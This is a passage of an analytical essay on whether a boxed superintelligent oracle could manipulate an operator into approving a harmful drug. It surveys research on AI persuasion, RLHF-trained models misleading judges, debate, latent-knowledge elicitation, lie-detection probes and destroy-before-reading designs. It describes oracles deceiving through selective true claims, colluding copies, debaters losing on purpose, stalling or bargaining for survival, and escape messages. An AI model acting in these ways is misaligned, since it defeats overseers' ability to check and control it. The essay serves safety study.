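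A second experiment found a much weaker effect when the AI argued covertly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, they instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other participants used an ordinary version throughout, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

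Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. A more sensitive measure that combined three questions showed a small but detectable effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

The covert version brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten participants never came across the subject. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was only about a fifth as large as in the open conversation. The covert remarks were short, with a median of 54 words on the topic per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

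In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Karthik Tadepalli argues that strong results in studies don't carry over to the real world, since no effects are visible outside experiments. This is a serious point about elections, because most voters never have a long political discussion with a chatbot. But the operator's job includes reading the design document, so in this respect their position is closer to the open conversation.

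An operator who knows that the oracle might be trying to persuade them could still be persuaded. On average, participants in the open conversation moved towards the chatbot's position, even though they rated it as far more biased and more intent on persuading them than people who had chatted with it about autumn did.

### From opinions to technical answers

Changing someone's opinion of a basic income is different from getting them to approve a faulty drug. Most policy questions have no agreed correct answer, so a person whose opinion moves 13 points has not necessarily made a mistake. The participants also had little to lose and no way to run an experiment, whereas a chemist reading a design document has years of training and can order one. Nobody can convert a 13-point shift in agreement into a probability of approving a faulty drug.

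The experiments are more relevant to questions that the operator's lab tests don't settle, such as whether the liver study is worth a year's delay or whether the two sick mice were a coincidence. These questions have right answers, but the operator has to decide them by weighing arguments, much as the participants did.

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the facts in the conversations. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views moved better than the number of accurate claims did. People were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

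In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could shift belief substantially in both directions, and it was not consistently more persuasive when arguing for the truth. Participants who heard it argue for the conspiracy rated it as more informative than the others did, and trusted AI more afterwards.

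The truth still had some advantages. Arguments against the conspiracies produced more of the very large changes in belief, and later corrections undid the effect of the misleading conversations. Telling the AI to use only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. But a correction has to come from somebody who knows the truth, and an operator with a new drug may not have such a person. Restricting the AI to accurate claims would help only if somebody could enforce the restriction, and even then the AI could mislead by choosing which true claims to present.

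### Systems rewarded for approval

An AI can learn to mislead its judge without any hidden plan if developers reward it for the judge's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people rate a model's answers and a second model learns to predict those ratings. Developers then adjust the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Correctness affects the result only to the extent that the raters notice it.

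Suppose a judge approves 90 per cent of correct answers, 30 per cent of plainly written wrong ones and 65 per cent of wrong ones written to convince. On an easy question, an honest attempt is right 95 per cent of the time, so the judge approves it with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 87 per cent, which is higher than the 65 per cent for a convincing wrong answer. On a hard question, where an honest attempt is right only 40 per cent of the time, its approval rate falls to 54 per cent, and training favours the convincing wrong answer.

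A superintelligence that always answered correctly might get the judge's approval 90 per cent of the time. It could do better with a wrong answer that the judge approved 95 per cent of the time, perhaps because the truth sounds implausible. A system that pursues approval gives the answer that sounds best to the judge, which is the correct answer only when nothing else sounds better.

The way approval is counted can also distort answers. A critic of one design for a boxed AI imagined a system that earns reward only while the operator stays in a sealed room with it. The operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. The system answers no, because a yes would make the operator leave and end the reward.

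Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried to measure the effect on human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using models that are now long out of date. In one task, 35 people read a model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long story, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

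Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people accepted their wrong answers more often.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward from ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward from general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

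The programs are the closest match to the drug trial. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote, but only 27 per cent of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program passed 58 per cent of the full set, but failed the first test an evaluator tried. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their own few tests.

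In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reported serious problems with how the models had learned. The software had cut the stories so short that in 86 to 88 per cent of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model did not receive the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. When the researchers supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

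The original researchers replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because real judges with limited time can't check a long source either. They stood by their claim that the deception was unintended.

The critics are persuasive about ordinary training. If a model can find the right answer and is rewarded for it, it has much less to gain from misleading anyone, as in the easy question above. But they also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They object to how the models became misleading, while the error rates came from real people judging the results. Those people accepted more wrong answers than before, even though they spent as long on them and, with programs, wrote slightly more tests. For premise 4, it hardly matters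 whether a bug, a reward or a hidden aim produced the misleading arguments.

The operator may also be in much the same position as the faulty reward model, which was given an argument and two possible answers but not the story that settled the question. The operator has to judge a drug's design and the argument for it without knowing what the drug will do in thirty years.

### One message or a conversation

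An oracle that talks with the operator can learn from each reply. Suppose there are eight kinds of operator, each of whom would give in to a different argument. The oracle could identify the operator's kind with three well-chosen yes-or-no questions, since 2³ is 8, and then use only the argument that works. An oracle that can write just one message, and knows nothing else about its reader, has to guess which argument will work or include all eight.

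Including all eight arguments may work if the message can be long, though the seven unsuitable ones might make a careful reader suspicious. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that more claims might persuade more people partly because each extra claim raises the chance of including one that suits the listener. An operator who wants to keep the oracle from including an argument for every kind of reader should therefore limit both the length and the number of messages.

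The experiments only partly separate these effects. Tadepalli summarises an analysis of seven earlier studies, in which much of the variation in AI's persuasiveness depended on the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its replies, its effect fell by about 30 per cent, but it could still respond to what people said. Tuxedage thought preparation mattered more than improvisation, and advised anyone playing the AI to write a script beforehand because there is no time to think during the game. A superintelligence could presumably write a better script than a person could, although it would also have less need for one.

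The operator also benefits from a conversation, because they can ask the oracle to explain a doubtful step, or ask the same question in two ways and compare the replies. But people may not use this opportunity well. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI argued with people about matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who knew it was an AI argued back less than those who believed it was a person, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change an AI's mind, and it persuaded them more.

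If the oracle sends only one message, the operator can read it at their own pace, put it away for a week and show it to colleagues, and the oracle learns nothing from their reactions unless someone goes back to it with questions. Destroying the oracle before anyone reads the message would rule that out. Even then, the oracle could have tailored the message to whatever the question revealed about the person asking.

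The difference would be largest when a test goes badly. Suppose three mice die in the first week. An oracle that is still running can study the laboratory's report and suggest that a contaminated batch killed them, with details that fit. If it could write only one message, before the tests began, it would have to foresee the deaths and put the excuse in the design document, which would give chemists good reason to worry about the drug.

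## Second opinions and evidence from inside the system

An operator who doubts the oracle's excuse for the dead mice could ask another AI about it, have two AIs argue about the drug, or record what happens inside the oracle's computer while it answers. Premise 1 leaves out these methods because it assumes the operator judges the system only by its answers and tests of them. Evidence from these methods is useful to the extent that the oracle did not choose it.

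### Asking several systems

Suppose the operator asks three oracles whether the drug will damage the liver within ten years. Each is honest but wrong 10 per cent of the time, and all three answer that the drug is safe. The operator can update the odds that the drug is safe with the same rule used earlier for the odds of honesty.

A single "safe" answer is 9 times as likely if the drug is safe as if it is not (0.9 ÷ 0.1). If the three oracles err independently, the ratio for three "safe" answers is 729 (0.9³ ÷ 0.1³). If they always make the same mistakes, the second and third answers add no information, and the ratio is still 9. The table gives the operator's confidence, starting from even odds.

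| Who says "safe" | Chance that all are wrong together | Ratio | Confidence that the drug is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One oracle | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| Three, with independent errors | 0.1% | 729 | 99.9% |
| Three, with half their errors shared | 5% | 16 | 94% |
| Three, with identical errors | 10% | 9 | 90% |

In the third row, a shared flaw misleads all the oracles together 5 per cent of the time, perhaps because they learned from the same faulty study. Adding more oracles would hardly help, because the majority would still be wrong at least 5 per cent of the time. The ratio for a majority verdict could never exceed 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19.

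Some evidence suggests that copies of one model make poor second opinions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), panels of seven AI judges answered questions about little-known technologies and then discussed them. The researchers had given some judges a true belief about the subject and others a false one. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels, which drew on five different models, from 58 to 64 per cent. When all seven judges were copies of one model, accuracy fell from 51 to 48 per cent, which could be chance. Outnumbered copies with the right answer gave it up about twice as often as outnumbered copies with a wrong answer corrected theirs. The judges on mixed panels also had different personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole difference.

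Shared aims are a worse problem than shared errors. If the operator runs three copies of one oracle, either all three are honest or all three are deceptive. Deceptive copies that aim to get the drug approved will always call it safe, while three honest copies with independent errors will all call it safe at most 73 per cent of the time. A unanimous "safe" would therefore lower the chance that the copies are honest from 50 per cent to at most 42 per cent.

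Oracles from different developers are more useful, because a deceptive oracle that expects honest ones to answer the same question risks being noticed if it lies. But oracles from different developers may still share the same aims, and even those with different aims might cooperate, as Christiano's genies might.

Agreement is also hard to check for when a question has many good answers, because three honest oracles would probably design three different molecules. The operator can instead take one oracle's design and ask another to look for flaws in it.

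### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to judge systems that know more than they do. Two AIs, usually copies of one model, receive a question and opposite answers to defend. They take turns arguing, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI, picks the winner. When developers use debate for training, each AI earns reward by winning. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, because a liar has to defend every step of a false argument and the opponent has to refute only one.

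Suppose one oracle argues that the drug is safe, and its opponent replies that the liver turns the drug into a poison. The first oracle says the amounts are too small to matter. The opponent then names one measurement that would show otherwise, and that a technician could make in an afternoon. The operator can use that measurement to settle the dispute without understanding the rest of the drug's chemistry.

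Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is right about half the time. A person judging that adviser's argument is in a similar position to an operator with one oracle that may be deceptive. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 over 448 sessions of each kind. Half of the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. Carro and colleagues also tested people on subjects such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and about half of their participants started with a mistaken general belief.

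| Study | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, but a single adviser did not. Even with debate, judges in the later study were often wrong, and guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. Their accuracy rose from 46 to 65 per cent when the researchers combined several judges' verdicts and gave more weight to the confident ones.

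The single adviser had more influence than the averages suggest. When people in Rahman and colleagues' study began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, they ended with the right answer only 49 per cent of the time. The adviser was more persuasive when it argued for the right answer, correcting 75 per cent of the people who had begun with the wrong one.

Results with AI judges are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that drop could be chance. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI solved programming and logic problems and a second AI, free to agree or disagree, criticised the solution. The critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In those three,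 judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also tended to repeat the critic's objection as evidence without checking it. An operator could make the same mistake by counting objections to a drug without testing any of them.

Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and that further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Longer debates may matter more when the judge is weak, and the operator would be a very weak judge of a superintelligence. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used debate to train models, found that an extra turn helped when the researchers weakened the judge, but not with their standard judge.

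In the earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues summarise, debate gave the most encouraging results when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. When the judge could see everything, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the early success may therefore have come from debaters finding useful passages for the judge. That would help an operator who lacks time to read 400 pages more than one who could not understand them.

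Debate also leaves room for manipulation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about detective stories and choose the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to include jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early point meant to influence how readers judged the rest. The rewriting raised the share of people who chose that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether the side was right or wrong. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, and a deceptive oracle might choose among its drafts in a similar way.

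### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can also win with a false argument in which nobody can find the false step. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose a debater claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. The debater splits the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so the opponent knows that at least one of the 1,000 claims is false. But no known method could identify a false one in a reasonable time. If the rules require the opponent to challenge a single claim, it will almost certainly choose a true one and lose. In this example the opponent could show the judge the quick test instead, but no such test exists for most claims about a drug.

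Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose different rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A prover still breaks the argument into smaller claims, but its opponent, the estimator, gives probabilities for the claims instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then pick a claim, say whether its probability is too high or too low, and debate that claim next.

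In the example, the estimator could reply that one of the ranges contains a divisor but that it can't tell which. If the prover can't locate the divisor either, it can't reliably identify a wrong probability, so it loses on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do this against any dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover has.

As a result, some correct arguments lose too. Suppose a drug is safe only if 50 separate claims are all true. If each has a 99.9 per cent chance of being true and the claims are independent, the drug is 95 per cent likely to be safe. If each has a 98 per cent chance, the figure is 36 per cent. An estimator could defeat a sound argument by doubting each claim very slightly. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the claims don't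 greatly change the conclusion. A prover could make a more stable argument from several studies that each support the drug's safety on their own.

The proof shows that a good estimator of manageable size exists, but its method for constructing one requires already knowing the true answers. Developers would have to hope that training finds such an estimator. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier draft, which had defined stability in a way that didn't work.

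These results assume that both systems want to win the debate, but the operator's oracles may care more about what happens to the drug. If both want a harmful drug approved, the one assigned to attack it can raise weak objections and lose on purpose. The operator would then read a lively debate in which neither oracle mentioned the real flaw.

### Advice from a stronger chess player

Chess offers an easy way to study advice from a possible enemy, because programs already play far better than people and the winner is clear. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed giving a player an AI adviser chosen at random. One kind of adviser is designed to help the player win, while the other is designed to make the player lose by giving bad advice that looks good. The player knows the chance of getting each kind, but not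 which one they have.

Researchers could then find out how likely an adviser must be to have friendly aims before its advice is worth hearing. Miller and colleagues thought that if players ignored any adviser with less than a 40 per cent chance of being friendly, this would be worse news for future oracles than if the cutoff were 20 per cent. The experiment could also show whether players should follow only moves they understand. A friendly adviser's best move may look absurd to a weaker player, and a hostile adviser can give any explanation that a friendly one can.

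An adviser can be worth following even if it is probably hostile. In another of their examples, a prize lies behind one of N doors and only the oracle knows which. A player who guesses wins with probability 1/N, so the player should follow the oracle if the chance that it is friendly is higher than 1/N. With 100 doors, following an oracle that has a 2 per cent chance of being friendly doubles the player's chance of winning. Searching for a cure among thousands of molecules is similar in that nearly every guess will fail. But a player who opens the wrong door only misses out on the prize, while a hostile oracle's molecule could be much worse than no drug.

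People began playing a version of this game on LessWrong in 2023. A user called Zane proposed it on 25 October, according to the forum's *Chess* page. A weak player faced a chess computer with advice from three stronger players, one honest and two secretly trying to make the weak player lose. The advisers discussed each move with the player by text.

The player won the first game, which is mildly encouraging, but did so without working out whom to trust. Afterwards, the player thought there was a 70 per cent chance that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser. The deceivers had suggested mostly good moves in the first half of the game to earn trust, and one of them had steered the player away from a mistake that the honest adviser had recommended.

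A near-beginner lost the second game. The decisive mistake was capturing a rook on a deceiver's advice while time was running out, although the honest adviser called it a terrible blunder. The player had also misunderstood some chess notation and hadn't realised that there were two deceivers. The skill gap was wider than in the first game, so the advisers could seldom discuss specific moves far ahead. They had to argue about general strategy instead, which made it harder for the honest adviser to justify good suggestions.

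Zane never organised a third game, so the results give little evidence of how often an honest adviser would prevail. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026), AI agents played in groups of four. The groups typically finished about two pawns ahead of their opponent, but nearly three pawns behind when one agent argued for bad moves.

### Asking another AI to spot manipulation

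An operator could ask another AI to read the design document first and flag anything manipulative. In an online exchange with Wei Dai, Christiano argued that recognising a manipulative message takes roughly as much sophistication as writing one. This is clearest when an attacker drafts many messages and sends the one it expects to work best, because an equally capable defender can also predict that message's effect and warn the reader.

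If Christiano is right, a weak AI cannot protect the operator from a superintelligence. The operator would need a second superintelligence, and would have to know that it was on their side.

Wei Dai doubted that even a defender equal to the attacker could tell manipulation from ordinary persuasion, especially on philosophical questions where nobody knows how to identify an error. Christiano partly agreed. The defender can see that a message will make the reader more confident, but it can't see the drafts the attacker rejected, so it may be unable to tell whether the message is unusually persuasive or the reader ought to be persuaded. But he thought that after several messages the defender would notice errors that kept pushing in one direction. If an oracle sends only one message, the defender has no such pattern to notice.

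### Training a system to report what it knows

If the oracle chose its molecule because it would cause damage after thirty years, something inside the oracle represents that damage. Many researchers hope to read such knowledge directly from inside the system. Smith and Chughtai (2025) describe the common argument that only such methods could detect strategic deception, because a sufficiently capable schemer would behave almost exactly like an honest system.

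The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, called the problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains it with an AI that guards a diamond. The AI controls traps and machinery that are too complicated for people to follow, so people check a camera image to see whether the diamond is still there. If a thief steals the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens, people will reward the AI even though it failed to protect the diamond.

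The proposed remedy is to attach a second system, a reporter, that reads the guard's internal workings and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train the reporter on cases where they know the answer. But two very different reporters could do equally well in this training. A direct translator reports the information the guard holds, while a human simulator predicts what a person looking at the evidence would believe and gives that as its answer.

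Suppose the operator trains a reporter for the drug oracle on 10,000 questions about well-studied compounds, scoring it against chemists' answers. If those answers are all correct, a human simulator and a direct translator both score 10,000. If 20 are wrong, the simulator still scores 10,000 because it repeats the chemists' mistakes, but the translator scores 9,980, so training would favour the simulator. The two would differ most on the question the operator cares about, which is what the new drug does after thirty years, because the oracle may contain information about this that the chemists lack.

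One idea is to have a cleverer person set up cases that fool ordinary observers and label them correctly. A reporter that repeated the observers' beliefs would be penalized. But a reporter could still pass by predicting the cleverer person's beliefs, and a superintelligence might be able to fool that person too.

Another idea is to favour simpler reporters. The guard has already worked out where the diamond is, so translating its conclusion might be simpler than simulating a human mind. But if the guard represents the diamond as a huge collection of separate atoms, translation could be more complicated.

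A third idea is for the operator to connect the reporter to an AI that works in a completely different way, much as you might play a Japanese recording to an interpreter of Chinese whom you suspect of faking. A reporter that had been translating should get confused, while one that had only been saying what people expect would carry on as before. The center considered about a dozen approaches and found none entirely satisfactory.

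### Detecting lies from internal states

Researchers have made more progress on the narrower task of detecting when a model outputs a statement it represents as false. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations. To build a lie detector, researchers record these numbers while the model gives answers already known to be honest or dishonest. They fit a simple formula, called a probe, that turns the numbers into a score. Answers that score above a chosen threshold count as lies.

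*Did you lie?* (2026) describes one such probe. The researchers asked a model which country a famous city was in, after telling it to be honest, to lie and later confess, or to lie and stick to it. They then asked whether it had lied in its last message and trained the probe on the activations at its yes-or-no answer. To test probes, they used only questions that the model answered correctly when it had no reason to lie, so that a wrong answer was more likely to be a lie than a mistake.

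Results vary widely with the model and the kind of lie.

| Source | What the model did | How well a probe detected it |
|---|---|---|
| *Telling FIBS* (2026) | Falsely denied having a hidden goal | Caught 94% of denials, with 2% false alarms |
| *Telling FIBS* | Denied a trained habit of underperforming at mathematics | Ranked a lie above an honest answer 63% of the time (guessing gives 50%) |
| *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) | Hid hostile aims by lying | Caught 100% |
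| *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* | Rationalised its hostile aims | Caught 0% |

Researchers had deliberately trained all of these models to misbehave. *Telling FIBS* suggests that the probe for the mathematics model may not have been faulty, because that model did not necessarily believe it had the habit. The figure rose from 63 to 93 per cent once the model's conversation included an example of the behaviour. The probe's failure on the fanatic is harder to excuse, because it looked for signs of internal conflict, and a model that has convinced itself that its aims are good shows none. An oracle might pass in the same way if it sincerely believed that people would be better off after its drug did its damage.

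A probe can also learn to recognise the wrong thing. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs. It notes that one probe, trained on bare factual statements, can struggle when the same kind of statement appears in a chat. It is also unclear what a good lie detector should report when a model playing a flat-earther says the earth is flat, because the model isn't trying to fool anyone.

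The larger problem for the operator is that a model can deceive without lying. Researchers often define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, so a probe would find no lie in a drug's design document that is accurate but leaves out the damage the drug would do. The operator could ask directly, "Do you know of any effect of this drug that I would reject?" A deceptive oracle would then have to admit the effect, refuse to answer, or tell a lie that the probe might catch. I think this is the most promising use of probes here, since the operator doesn't have to guess what the damage is.

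### How far each source moves the odds

The accuracy figures from these experiments convert to likelihood ratios like those for the three oracles. If a judge is right 70.1 per cent of the time, whichever answer is true, its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.701 ÷ 0.299, or 2.3. If a probe catches 94 per cent of lies and raises false alarms on 2 per cent of honest answers, the absence of an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 ÷ 0.06, or 16, in favour of honesty.

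| Evidence | Ratio in a good case | Ratio in a bad case |
|---|---|---|
| Three oracles say the drug is safe | 729, with honest oracles and independent errors | 1, if all three want it approved regardless |
| A person decides after a debate that the drug is safe | 2.3 or 1.4, using the accuracy of the two studies of human judges | 1, if both debaters want it approved and the judge knows nothing about it |
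| The oracle denies knowing of any harm and a probe raises no alarm | 16, using the best result from *Telling FIBS* | About 1, if the oracle is like the fanatic |

Part of the ratio for debate comes from what the judges already knew, since their answers had a ratio of 1.7 before the debates about COVID-19. The debate itself therefore added little, although it might add much more with a more capable judge or a flaw that a simple measurement could expose.

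The operator has to allow for the chance of being in a bad case without knowing it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the probe doesn't work on a superintelligence and never raises an alarm. The likelihood ratio for silence then falls from 16 to about 6. Even if the probe were otherwise perfect, the ratio could not exceed 10, because a deceiver would still pass at least one time in ten. Repeating the test would not raise this limit. The same limit applies to three oracles that have a 10 per cent chance of sharing a hostile aim.

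An operator who starts at even odds and needs such a source to raise them to 1,000 to 1 must be sure that the source has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing completely. Experiments on weaker models can't establish that, because a superintelligence might represent its knowledge differently or have aims that nobody trained into the test models. The operator could become more confident by learning how the oracle's developers built it and what its internal states mean, but the plan to test the answers and destroy the system was supposed to work without that understanding.

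## Destroying the system before reading its answer

Under the destroy-first rule, the operator destroys the oracle before reading its answer. Suppose that on Monday the operator asks the oracle for a drug that cures the cancer. The computer saves the answer to a file, and the operator wipes everything else without opening the file. On Tuesday the operator reads the file and sends the design to the chemists. The table compares this rule with the test-first order.

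| Step | Test-first order | Destroy-first rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator asks for a drug | The operator asks for a drug |
| 2 | The oracle writes a design | The oracle writes a design, and the computer stores it unread |
| 3 | The operator reads the design and asks about it | The operator destroys the oracle |
| 4 | Chemists test the drug, and the oracle can comment on the results | The operator reads the design |
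| 5 | The operator accepts or rejects the drug | Chemists test the drug |
| 6 | The operator destroys the oracle | The operator accepts or rejects the drug |

Moving the destruction from step 6 to step 3 takes several things away from the oracle:

- It can't hold a conversation, so it can't explain away three dead mice.
- It can't bargain for its survival by offering a second drug in exchange for another week.
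- It can't watch how the operator reacts and adapt its arguments.
- It can't collect any reward that depends on somebody reading the answer.

Destroying the oracle before reading its message does not prevent the message itself from being harmful. If the file describes a drug that causes damage after thirty years, the drug will cause that damage whether or not the oracle still exists.

The half-hour deadline also removes the oracle's incentive to stall. In an early discussion of boxed AIs, a commenter compared the AI to an inventor whom a dictator has captured and ordered to build a superweapon. The inventor expects to die once the weapon works, so they show off expensive prototypes and ask for more resources while they look for a way out. If the operator tested each answer before wiping the computer, an oracle could stall in the same way with a series of promising but flawed drugs. With a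 fixed deadline, the operator wipes the computer at half past nine whatever is in the file.

### Early versions of the rule

A 2010 proposal on LessWrong was to run the AI in encrypted form and decrypt its output only after dismantling it. Christiano described a simpler version in 2012, in an online argument about how to stop an oracle from affecting the world outside its box. The AI gets a goal and a register, a small piece of memory that holds its answer. After thirty minutes, its owners shred everything in the box except the register. After an hour, they remove the register and read it. The AI loses points for any predictable effect it has on the outside world during that hour, but not for the effects of its answer, because its owners read the answer only afterward.

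An AI that wanted people to press its reward button could then influence them only through whatever fitted in the register. Christiano conceded that the AI "could choose its answer maliciously", and he was very sceptical that anyone could prevent this. He also doubted that programmers could define the hour, or the inside of the box, precisely enough for an AI.

Another participant asked whether the penalty for side effects added any safety, suggesting that the scheme might just be an AI that cares about nothing after the next hour, with a limit on the length of its answer and a bomb under the computer. Christiano replied that the penalty only formalised "stay in the box". The operator in the cancer drug example can leave out the penalty, because that example already assumes a perfect box.

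Someone else disputed the word "maliciously", arguing that an AI that cares only about giving a correct answer within the hour has no reason to give a malicious one. A further reply suggested that Christiano meant an AI whose goals only roughly match ours, which would use its answer to advance its own goals. Both points are sound, but they apply to AIs with different aims, and the operator doesn't know which kind they have.

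### Safe but useless

Armstrong and O'Rourke examine the rule with a simple decision model in which an oracle must choose one output in response to a question. Most outputs end the episode, the period over which the oracle's reward counts, in the ordinary way. But Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that at least one output would get the oracle released, and that release brings the highest possible reward. Nobody knows whether such an output exists, but they assume the worst because a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones.

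The table adds some invented rewards. Under the test-first order, the oracle chooses the escape message.

| Output | Reward if the operator reads it before shutdown | Reward if the operator reads it after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| A drug that works | 0.8 | 0 |
| A page of random letters | 0.1 | 0 |
| A message that leads to release | 1 | 0 |

Under the destroy-first rule, the oracle has no incentive to give the escape message, but also none to give the working drug rather than the random letters. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore call this design safe but "totally useless", and add occasional runs in which an automatic system scores an answer that nobody reads.

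This model is safe only because the oracle's possible answers tie in expected reward, and even a small chance of an early reading breaks the tie. Suppose the oracle assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to the operator getting impatient and reading the answer before the shutdown. Its expected rewards are then 0.0008, 0.0001 and 0.001. Each is a thousandth of its value under the test-first order, so the escape message again has the highest expected reward. An oracle that only maximises expected reward will act on even a tiny chance when it has nothing else to gain. The operator must either convince it that an early reading is impossible or give it something to gain from a good answer.

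Calling the oracle "useless" also assumes that it works out what it will gain before every answer. Developers reward today's language models during training, and afterwards the models keep answering in the ways that training favoured, without needing a new reward each time. A trained oracle might likewise design a good drug without expecting a reward. But the operator still couldn't rely on its verdict of "safe", because training can also favour persuasive answers, as it did in the experiments with human judges.

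### What the oracle cares about

Whether the rule removes the motive to manipulate depends on the oracle's aims.

| What the oracle cares about | Why it might manipulate the operator | Does the motive survive the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Its reward before shutdown | Approval or release would increase the reward | No |
| The state of the world afterwards | The operator's decisions affect the world | Yes |
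| The success of copies or successors | The operator might build or run them | Yes |

An oracle that cares only about the reward it gets before half past nine on Monday gains nothing if someone reads its answer on Tuesday. Armstrong and O'Rourke have this kind of oracle in mind. In *Oracle paper*, a forum thread in which Armstrong announced their work, one participant imagined an oracle that answers every question with the same escape message, knowing that somebody will eventually read it. Armstrong replied that an oracle with this kind of reward has no interest in the long term. Another participant asked whether he was just assuming that the AI would "play nice". He answered that people give the oracle its reward, so in theory they can define it to stop at shutdown and train the oracle accordingly.

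That answer helps a developer more than the operator in the drug case, who doesn't know what the oracle wants. A commenter on *What's the problem with oracular AIs?*, another forum discussion, called this kind of oracle myopic and wrote, "If you can create a myopic oracle, you don't die." Creating one is difficult because the trained system may still care about something that happens after shutdown, even if the developer stops counting the reward at that point.

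Even a myopic oracle might have a reason to send an escape message if it thinks about other oracles like itself. A participant in *Oracle paper* raised this problem for a related design. Suppose an oracle that got free would release all the others. Our oracle can't cause that before its shutdown, but its choice is evidence about what similar oracles have already chosen, much as a person who decides to vote may conclude that like-minded people are voting too. It might estimate its chance of release before half past nine as 1 in a billion if it writes an ordinary answer and 2 in a billion if it writes an escape message. If every other reward is zero, the escape message is the better choice. The participant wasn't sure that a superintelligence would reason like this, but couldn't rule it out. The operator can weaken the reasoning by ensuring that no similar oracle has run before.

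Destroying the oracle before reading its answer gives little protection if the oracle cares about what happens afterwards. An oracle that wants fewer people to be alive in fifty years can put the design for a harmful drug in the file, and the design can still cause harm after the oracle is gone.

An oracle that wants patients to recover is in the same position. It will never see the patients, but it can still help them by designing a good drug. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, where nothing rewards a good answer, only concern for what happens later could make an oracle write one. The rule alone therefore gets useful answers only from oracles that care about the future, and it does not restrain the hostile ones among them.

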